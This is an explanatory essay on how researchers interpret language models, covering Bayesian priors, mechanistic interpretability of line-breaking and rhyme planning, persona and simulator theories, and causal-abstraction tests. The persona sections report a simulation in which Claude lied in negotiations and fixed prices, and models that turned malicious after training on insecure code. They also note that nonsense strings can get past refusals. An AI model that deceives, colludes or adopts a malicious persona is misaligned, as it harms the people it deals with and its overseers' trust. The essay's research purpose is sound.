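Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of common words. This could explain why it did best on English words with a shift of 3, the shift that Julius Caesar used. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the 36-point gap at a shift of 9, which is rare online. A general preference for probable text would produce a gap at every shift. However, each group had only 25 texts, so one text changes the score by 4 points and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

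GPT-4o could write down the right rule but didn't apply it reliably. When the researchers asked it for a table of letter mappings along with the answer, every valid table it produced was correct, but with a shift of 9, it got only 2 percent of the texts exactly right.

In November 2026, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a model's prior directly. They gave small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Written with logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

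log odds of the answer = log odds from the prior + weight of the evidence

A random string is equally compatible with every shift, so the evidence term is zero and the model's answers reflect its prior. All three models clearly favoured some shifts over others. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters strongly favoured one shift, perhaps because Caesar's is so well known. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

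This is more direct evidence of a prior than a pattern of mistakes is, but it tests only half of McCoy's explanation, which also requires models to combine the prior with evidence from the message. Cheng and colleagues kept the evidence term constant in all their experiments and left prompts with real evidence for later work. They also stress that their formula summarises a model's behaviour without assuming that the model carries out Bayesian inference.

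### Comparing models with an ideal reasoner

Comparing a language model with an ideal reasoner can be useful even if the model doesn't reason that way, because the differences show what still needs explaining. An ideal reasoner's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 systematically broke rules like this one. When the researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, GPT-4's answers varied most for events of mid-range probability. People's judgments show both patterns.

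*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a difference in performance that points to the algorithmic level. Its tests gave models the frequencies of combined outcomes. Suppose that of 100 days, 30 were rainy and cold and 10 were rainy and warm. The probability that a day was rainy and cold is 30 percent, which a model can almost read off. To find the probability that a rainy day was cold, it must first pick out the 40 rainy days and then divide 30 by 40, which gives 75 percent. All the models handled the first kind of question fairly well, but the second kind was harder, especially for smaller models. Every model struggled to produce random examples that matched the second kind of probability.

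Both questions are trivial for an ideal reasoner. To explain why one is harder for a language model, we have to consider the steps the model takes.

### Inferring representations from answers

Companies often keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders have to study these models through their answers. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. One of their methods is to ask people how similar the things in many different pairs are, and then use a technique called multidimensional scaling to arrange the things as points, with similar things close together.

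Raja Marjieh and colleagues applied this method to language models in six areas of perception, including colour and musical pitch. Ku and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, describe the results for pitch. The models' similarity ratings fell as two notes moved further apart, but rose again at an octave. Points on a straight line can't reproduce this, because notes an octave apart would always be further from each other than notes a few steps apart. A helix fitted best, with each turn spanning an octave, so that every C lies directly above the C below it. People's judgments give the same shape, although GPT-3 was trained only on text.

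The result shows that text contains a surprising amount of information about perception and that models can use it. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 represents pitch internally as a helix. Books about music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike and have the same letter name, so a model could give ratings that fit a helix by recalling these facts. A researcher with access to the weights could check whether the model's internal representations of pitch form a helix.

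Mistakes can be more revealing, because a theory about a representation can predict which cases will go wrong. Someone who glances at a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle, which can happen if the mind stores colours and shapes separately and handles several objects at once. Declan Campbell and colleagues found similar mistakes in models that process both images and text, and the models made more of them when the objects in a scene had more features in common. Uselis and colleagues found that representing colour and shape separately helps image models recognise new combinations, but the mistakes Campbell and colleagues found suggest that it can also lead models to mix up the features of different objects.

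Indirect questions are useful when post-training has taught a model to be careful about a subject. GPT-4 advised against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers. But when researchers asked it to pair each word in a list with "Julia" or "Ben", it often chose Julia for "home" and "wedding" and Ben for "management" and "salary". The word task reveals an association that the direct question doesn't, though neither shows how the model stores it.

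### Which tools reach the implementation

Many different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so a study of the implementation has to examine or alter particular parts of the network. Ku and colleagues divide the tools for this into two groups. Some, such as the probes that recovered the board from Othello-GPT, are used to detect what information the parts contain, as brain imaging is in neuroscience. Others, such as activation patching, are used to change the parts and measure the effect on the output, much as neuroscientists use light to switch certain neurons on or off.

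Sparse autoencoders can serve both purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so people can often work out what each one stands for. Researchers can then strengthen a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, for example by becoming more honest.

As with Othello-GPT's board, researchers have to change the parts to show that the model uses them. Suppose they think they know where a model stores the carry in 47 + 38. They could run the model on 41 + 38, which has no carry, and copy the internal numbers from that place into the run on 47 + 38. If they are right, and nothing else has changed, the model should answer 75 instead of 85.

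Studies of this kind have found that a single behaviour can depend on many parts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) report that models recall facts through an "additive motif", in which several parts each contribute something and the network adds the contributions together. Here is a simplified illustration for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Next word | Added for a link to the Colosseum | Added for being a country | Total | Probability |
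|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 79% |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11% |

The model turns the totals into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Neither contribution alone is enough to pick out Italy, but together they make it clearly the most probable answer. Someone looking for a single part of the network that stores "the Colosseum is in Italy" might find nothing, even though the model gives the right answer.

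### Whether circuits are algorithms or implementations

Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons, weights and circuits at the implementation level. Keller and Eisenmann describe the implementation as the hardware, which engineers understand very well. They add that the program turning input into output is also well defined, as a series of matrix multiplications. But nobody can tell from either the hardware or the program what procedure the model has learned.

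Marr's cash register suggests a way to settle the question: ask what could change without changing the explanation. The same weights can run on different makes of chip and give the same output, apart from small rounding differences, so the weights are part of an algorithm that the chips implement. But two models trained from different random seeds can both learn to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came next, using different weights in different attention heads, so the weights are also an implementation of that procedure.

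A circuit can therefore belong to either level, depending on how a researcher describes it. "Head 5 in layer 2 attends to the token that head 3 in layer 1 has marked" describes the parts of one network, while "Mark each token with the one before it, then look for a match" is an algorithm that many networks could use. Bechtel and Shagrir similarly count patterns of organisation in biology as part of the algorithmic level. For example, biologists often find two components that each suppress the other, and this arrangement can act as a switch whatever the components are made of.

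*Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) concludes more generally that Marr's scheme is a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, meaning a simplification that lets through details it is supposed to hide. Where to draw the line between levels is usually a choice that researchers have to justify. The tokeniser, for example, is part of the problem because it defines the units the model has to predict, but it is also part of the representation because it determines how the model receives a number. An explanation of why a model miscounts letters might need both descriptions.

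This means that the claim "we found the algorithm" is incomplete unless researchers also state which changes to the network would leave that algorithm the same, though the levels can still be useful.

### Whether the levels need to be kept apart

Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that researchers can get far by working at only one level. Love, a psychologist, was writing about people, but the arguments also apply to language models. For example, Love argues that if a scanner could record the state of every neuron at every moment, the recordings alone wouldn't be enough to work out how to teach children or treat depression. Researchers already have the equivalent of that scanner for language models with public weights, because they can read every number at every step, but they still can't explain how these models do most of what they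 do.

Love objects that purely computational explanations are too easy to rescue. If people don't behave as an ideal reasoner would, a theorist can change the assumptions about their goals or surroundings until the ideal fits their behaviour. Algorithmic explanations have a different weakness, since several procedures can fit the same behaviour. Psychologists argued for decades over whether people learn a category by storing individual examples or by averaging them, because both theories matched people's choices. Love and colleagues compared the two theories with brain scans from one such task, and the stored-examples theory fitted the scans better.

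Love therefore recommends starting from models of the algorithm and testing them against evidence from the other two levels. This blurs the boundaries so much that one could conclude, Love suggests, that Marr's levels are no longer useful. But Love allows that they may help researchers be clear about what they are trying to contribute.

Bechtel and Shagrir reply to doubts like these that each level explains something the others don't. Their main example is a group of brain cells that controls where the eyes point. The cells receive signals about how fast the eyes should move and add them up over time to produce a signal for position. Recording the cells can show that they do this and how. Explaining why they add up speeds rather than, say, multiply them requires looking outside the brain. An eye's change in position is its speed added up over time, so the calculation in the brain matches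 what happens in the eye.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bechtel and Shagrir agree that findings at one level limit the possibilities at the others, and Love's use of brain scans to choose between two algorithms depends on distinguishing the algorithm from the brain. The questions at each level can be distinct even if the same evidence helps answer several of them. In the counting experiment, for example, recording every number inside GPT-4 might show how it arrived at 30, but it wouldn't show that 30 is a more likely answer than 29 because people write 30 more often.

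Love's worry about explanations that are too easy to rescue applies to McCoy's work, though more to the later study than the original. The original predicted three effects from the training objective, including that one would be weaker than the others, and the experiments could have contradicted these predictions. For o1, McCoy and colleagues explain the high scores by its training in reasoning and the remaining bias by its training on text, but almost any result would fit some mixture of the two. The explanation would be easier to test if it predicted how quickly the bias should shrink with more reinforcement learning, which researchers could check on copies of one model saved during that training.

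## What "just predicting the next token" does and does not explain

Critics often say that language models are "just predicting the next token". This correctly describes pretraining, but people usually also mean that models don't reason, or that they don't understand what they write. Evidence from models' internals bears much more directly on whether they reason than on whether they understand.

### The argument that text contains only form

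*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of the criticism. It starts from the view that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings. A child may hear "dog" while someone points at a dog, but a model gets only the word and the words around it. Its training data contain forms without meanings, so more text of the same kind can't supply the meanings.

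Bender and colleagues argue that model output seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning. When we read a stranger's words, we work out who the writer might be, what they believe and what they want to tell us. We do the same with a model's output, although nobody was trying to tell us anything. They describe a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, without reference to meaning. They call it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Good scores on tests of understanding don't persuade them otherwise, because models often did well by using accidental cues in the questions.

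Bender and colleagues also denied that guiding a model's output towards a certain style or topic gives the model an intention to communicate. They suggested that one way to distinguish guided output from intentional communication is to ask whether the system or the organisation running it is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

People now make a similar argument about post-training. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that developers also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), some readers replied that these are only extra layers on a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. The strongest form of the argument is that human ratings make some strings of words more probable than others but don't connect any of them to the world.

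The premise about form fits the text-only models of 2021 better than it fits current systems. Many models now train on images too, and reinforcement learning on code rewards programs that pass their tests when run, so training includes information about what code does, not only about what programmers tend to write. A defender of the premise could reply that a test result is another meaningless signal, but would need to explain why the signals that reach a person's brain are different.

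### Alexander's reply about levels

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that dismissing language models as "just predicting the next token" confuses levels of optimisation. Like Keller and Eisenmann, he points to evolution, which selected people for reproduction, though they can do arithmetic without thinking about having children. Similarly, a network selected for accurate prediction need not "think about" prediction.

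However, Alexander calls this comparison "slightly off". Training a model is more like the learning that a brain does during its lifetime. On a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Alexander therefore lines up people and models like this:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the learner | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
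| Learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | Knowledge of tigers, methods for doing sums | Probably also a model of the world |
| Underlying machinery | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns in the network's internal numbers |

Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" describes how it learned, but Alexander argues that this doesn't settle what it learned. A child might learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still ends up with a way of adding.

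This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the objective alone that a model can't reason. Like Keller and Eisenmann's analogy, though, it doesn't show that a model does reason. Evolution also produced grass and bacteria, which reproduce very successfully without thinking. The comparison with brains doesn't add much certainty either, because neuroscientists still debate how much of the brain's learning is explained by predictive coding.

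Alexander's defence of prediction also mostly doesn't address the argument from form. He defends what prediction can build, whereas Bender and colleagues object to what models learn from. Someone who sees a tiger is responding to the animal itself, while a model trained on text gets only sentences that people decided to write about it. Alexander mentions objections about the difference between tokens and sensations but leaves them for later.

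Machine Pareidolia's *The Cathedral and the Stones* argues much as Alexander does. A reader's comment below it suggests a middle position, that a model could learn much of the structure of the world without having seen it, because text already records that structure. Branwen's pretraining thesis also assumes that text does this. The commenter's position seems plausible, though it makes it harder to divide credit for the result between the model and the people who wrote the text.

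The training objective is more informative than the comparison with evolution suggests, since McCoy and colleagues used it to predict GPT-4's mistakes. But it can't show what procedure a model uses. Bender and colleagues made a claim about that procedure when they described models as stitching together sequences, and this part of their view can be tested.

### How a Claude model decides where to break a line

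Lines in emails, court rulings and computer code often have a fixed maximum width. To predict the line breaks in such text, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives a list of tokens that doesn't include how many characters each one contains.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it, in a study that first appeared in October 2025. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The likely next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so it won't fit. The model reaches the right prediction roughly as follows:

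1. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many characters the line contains so far. They use the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The model adds their estimates together, and heads in the next layer refine the total.
2. The model measures earlier lines in a similar way and records the length of each one at the line break that ends it.
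3. Other heads compare the current count with the width of the earlier lines. Each of these heads responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so together they show how many characters remain.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a line break and lower the probability of the word.

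The model represents each character count from 1 to 150 as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. If it used a single number that grew with the count, the 150 points would lie on a straight line, either too close together to tell apart or spread over an enormous range. A separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. The curve also makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. The head then responds when the end of the line is about five characters away.

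To check this account, the researchers replaced the stored count with the count for a different position, and the model's prediction of a line break changed. They also created an illusion using "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes and which some of the counting heads respond to. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

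Placing a line break is next-token prediction, and the model does it by estimating two lengths and comparing them rather than by looking up which token usually follows "called", so "haphazard stitching" is a poor description of how it does this task. But line length is a property of form, and a system could count characters perfectly without knowing what aluminium is. The experiment therefore has little bearing on whether models have access to meaning.

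Gurnee and colleagues left some of the process unexplained, including how the model combines earlier lines of different lengths and how it handles words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

### Whether models plan a rhyme in advance

A model trained to predict the next token can learn to work something out early because it will be useful later. Its prediction of each token uses the internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens. When it gives a rhyme too low a probability, training therefore also adjusts how it computes those numbers, including those from many tokens before.

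In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its end. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because their method missed some.

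Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide it into forward planning, in which the model represents a coming word in advance, and backward planning, in which it chooses the words in between so that they lead up to that word. They averaged a model's internal numbers at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model read a new line. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, gave these results for the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing":

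| Condition | Second line |
|---|---|
| Normal | Soaring above where true joy will sing |
| Pushed towards "-ight" | Soaring above bathed in a golden light |

In most of the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the planned rhyme had influenced the words before it. In four examples with Gemma 2, copying the outputs of two attention heads from the altered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect.

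The results of Maar and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that planning is universal in models of 1 billion parameters and up. In most of the models, the intervention worked well only on the last word of the first line, and changing how a model represents that word is much like changing the word itself. A model that did not plan, and used that word only when it reached the end of the second line, would also switch to the new rhyme.

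Stricter tests found less planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. That model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers pushed it towards a new rhyme, it produced one about 40 percent of the time, but the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. The model seemed to write most of the line freely and retrieve the rhyming sound near the end. On an easier task, choosing "a" or "an" before a word such as "accountant", only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it should have.

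*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily one can mistake stored information for a plan. In the largest models of three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at that point with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (95 percent confidence interval: 48 to 78 percent). It had almost no effect in any other model, even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because those models kept using the rhyme word itself instead of the information at the line break.

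Some models do plan, but learning to predict text doesn't generally produce planning, and size alone doesn't guarantee it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining might do little to encourage planning because the model always continues from the real document. If it fails to predict the "an" before "accountant", it still receives that "an" before its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, including the bad ones, so planning may help more. The higher scores Maar's team found in post-trained models are consistent with this.

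Another reader of *The Cathedral and the Stones* objects that most of the evidence for sophisticated mechanisms comes from Anthropic, which profits if people believe in them. The rhyme studies partly address this, because researchers at other institutions also found planning in open models, but it was less common than the rabbit example might suggest.

### Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

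People usually predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request by treating it as if it had goals and beliefs, not by examining its attention heads. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. To predict a chess program's next move, we could calculate what its circuits will do, or study its code and assume that it works as designed. It's much quicker to assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett argued, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs in the only sense that matters.

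Treating a model as if it pursues a goal can predict behaviour that its training objective doesn't. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Someone might expect this after assuming that the model was pursuing profit, but not from knowing only that it had learned to predict text.

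Attributing beliefs to a model works less well where a person would be consistent and the model isn't. For example, after learning that a composer wrote a certain piece, GPT-3 often couldn't name the piece's composer. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which makes it hard to say what it believed.

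It's also unclear whose beliefs they are. A base model can continue an astronomer's lecture or a flat-earther's blog post, and the two writers disagree about the shape of the Earth.

### Models as simulators and role-players

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus proposed distinguishing a model from the characters in its text. The laws of physics govern a world that contains people with goals, but the laws don't have those goals. Similarly, a base model can write as a character who has a goal without having that goal itself. This explains why changing the prompt can completely change a model's apparent opinions, since the prompt is evidence about who is writing.

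Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) describe chatbots as playing a role, and use the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from having a belief. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. It never chose an object, but was playing the part of someone who had. Dennett's strategy, applied directly to the chatbot, would wrongly predict the same object every time, because it would attribute to the chatbot a belief about one particular object.

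A weakness of the simulator view is that it is consistent with almost any behaviour, because web text contains almost every kind of character. Useful predictions also require a way to tell which character will appear.

### Which character post-training selects

Marks and colleagues, who cite janus and Shanahan as forerunners, suggest that a chatbot's model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, users mostly interact with this character, and each training example is evidence about what it is like.

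The account makes sense of a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. From the objective alone, one would expect only more insecure code, but a character who secretly puts security holes in someone's program is also more likely to be malicious in other ways.

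Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose there are only two possible characters, and the model sees one example of insecure code:

| | Helpful character | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the example | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 0.1% | 50% |
| Probability after an unasked example | 17% | 83% |
| Chance of writing it when asked | 90% | 90% |
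| Probability after a requested example | 99% | 1% |

If the user asked for insecure code, the example is no evidence of which character wrote it. The account therefore predicts that adding such a request to the training prompts should prevent the wider change, and experiments have found that it does. Developers call this inoculation prompting. Training changes the weights gradually and needn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the effect is in the predicted direction.

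Training a model to use archaic bird names had a similar effect. The model stated that the United States had 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. The account also fits odd claims models make about themselves. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". *llms roleplay characters* uses the same idea to explain why many chatbots sound like customer service. Most companies specify that the Assistant should be cheerful, helpful and inoffensive, and leave the base model to infer what kind of person is like that.

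Some evidence also comes from inside models. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on a kind of character the model already represented. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence researchers find towards this account.

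### Where explanation by character fails

Models also make mistakes that no plausible character would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Some will comply with a harmful request if it comes with a certain string of apparent nonsense. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's limits as an author. A novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a chemist who gets it wrong, without intending the chemist to be ignorant.

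This is reasonable for arithmetic, but it could explain away too much. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence of a character and any other behaviour counts as bad writing, nothing can contradict the account. A fairer test would be to predict how a new kind of training will change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations, as the account does for inoculation prompting. For mistakes in counting or arithmetic, it is better to look at the training objective and the mechanism. The "@@" illusion, for example, follows from how certain attention heads work, not from the Assistant's personality.

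The paper leaves open how complete its account is. The possibilities range from a model that only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own to one that plays the Assistant because doing so serves its own aims. Both could produce the same polite conversation, but if the model repeatedly acted towards an end that made no sense for the Assistant or any other character it might be playing, that would suggest the second.

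Even if the account were complete, Bender and colleagues could accept it and still deny that models mean what they write. A character in a novel can intend to warn someone although no real person is giving a warning. But a chatbot's replies reach real people, who may act on them, and the Assistant's modelled intentions help determine those replies. Someone who follows Dennett would say that this is enough for an intention to communicate, if attributing one predicts the replies well. Those who think communication requires a speaker who can answer for the truth of what they say would instead treat the company as the speaker.

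## How an explanation of a model's behaviour is tested

To test their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's stored character count and confirmed that its prediction changed. But a successful intervention can still mislead. Researchers have found incompatible explanations of one network that pass the same test, and have made models appear to follow algorithms that the models don't use.

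### Swapping one step of a sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out a general form of the test, which starts from a guess about the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. If so, it should store x + y somewhere along the way. The test has four steps:

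1. Choose a place in the network that might hold x + y.
2. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the internal numbers at that place.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the numbers at that place with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has 9 as the sum of the first two numbers instead of 3, and adding the third number gives 12. The network should therefore answer 12 instead of 6.

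*Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls 1, 2 and 3 the base input and 4, 5 and 6 the source input. The method applies activation patching to the network and adds an algorithm that determines in advance the right answer for every pair of inputs.

A single pair proves little. In this example, a place that held y + z would also change the answer to 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A different source input separates the two possibilities:

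| What the place holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network matches the algorithm on all of these pairs, and passes a similar test for the place that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share that match.

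Geiger and colleagues tried this on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on Google's BERT got 88 percent of such problems right, and a recurrent network got 46 percent. The researchers' algorithm compares matching phrases, then combines the results. Using swaps, they found part of this structure in the BERT network and none in the recurrent one. The structure may have helped BERT succeed, but BERT had also trained on a great deal of other text, unlike the recurrent network.

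### Variables spread over several neurons

A network may store two variables in the same neurons, for example one as the sum of two neurons' values and the other as their difference. Suppose the neurons have the values 5 and 1 on the base input, and 2 and 8 on the source input. To replace only the sum with its value on the source input, a researcher must change it from 6 to 10 and keep the difference at 4. This requires setting the neurons to 7 and 3, although neither neuron had its new value on either input.

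Geometrically, the researcher has rotated the axes so that one of them measures the sum. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, so researchers train the rotation automatically, adjusting it until the swaps give the answers the algorithm requires. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of circles and a pair of squares do, because the objects within each pair are identical. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are identical, then compares the two results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the axes.

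### One small network and thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check its possible circuits one by one.

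They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers when they removed everything else. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The circuits had 536 such readings each on average, or 45,543 altogether.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team tested two algorithms with swaps and found 159 ways to match their variables perfectly to the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm.

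As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one unnecessary connection, and a network can contain two working copies of the same procedure. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise that the researchers added, so many logic gates give the same outputs for them. A task with more varied inputs should rule out more explanations. The number did fall when the team trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, though it showed no clear further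 drop beyond four functions. The problem also occurs in tasks other than XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation must be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but predict the same motions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so well. But a perfect score on swaps doesn't establish the stronger claim that "we found the algorithm". Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't establish it either, since several explanations were about equally simple.

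### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a fairly simple way to translate a network's internal numbers into an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible translation, however complicated, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that every output is reachable from each layer.

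Roughly, such a translation can work out the input from the network's internal numbers, calculate what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and write in numbers that make the remaining layers give that answer. The network then passes the test because the translation has carried out the algorithm's computation.

The team showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a complicated translation, swapping this variable gave the right answer 100 percent of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. Linear translations, which include rotations, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

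Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system carries out any computation one likes. They reply that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child really compares the relations within two pairs, the same method should work when arrows replace the shapes. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task.

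An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. A translation they trained on one set of names failed on new names. A variable that recorded who gave the mango should work for any names. Researchers should therefore test a translation on cases of a different kind from those used to fit it, though this test can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions about the new cases.

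A test can support a false explanation even when it allows only linear translations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for an absurd rule in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't normally follow this rule. Yet with a linear translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swaps made it behave as if it did, even on sentences held back from training.

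The model's internal numbers contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more probable. The translation linked these two directions, although the model itself doesn't, so swapping in numbers from a sentence about a woman also pushed the model towards "are". A useful control is therefore to run the same search for a rule that the model plainly doesn't follow. If that rule also passes, passing is only weak evidence for the sensible rule.

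### Neurons or directions

An explanation in terms of single neurons needs no trained translation, so it leaves less room for this kind of artefact. But for years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to describe, because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes the usual alternative, that concepts behave roughly like directions in the space of a network's internal numbers. A direction can combine many neurons, for example by adding their values.

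Some of the evidence for directions comes from the network that compared pairs of objects, because its variables appeared only after a rotation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count follows a curve through about six dimensions, which also doesn't fit the idea that each concept has its own neuron. If a model represents more features than it has neurons, as Liu's account of scaling laws assumes, some features must share neurons.

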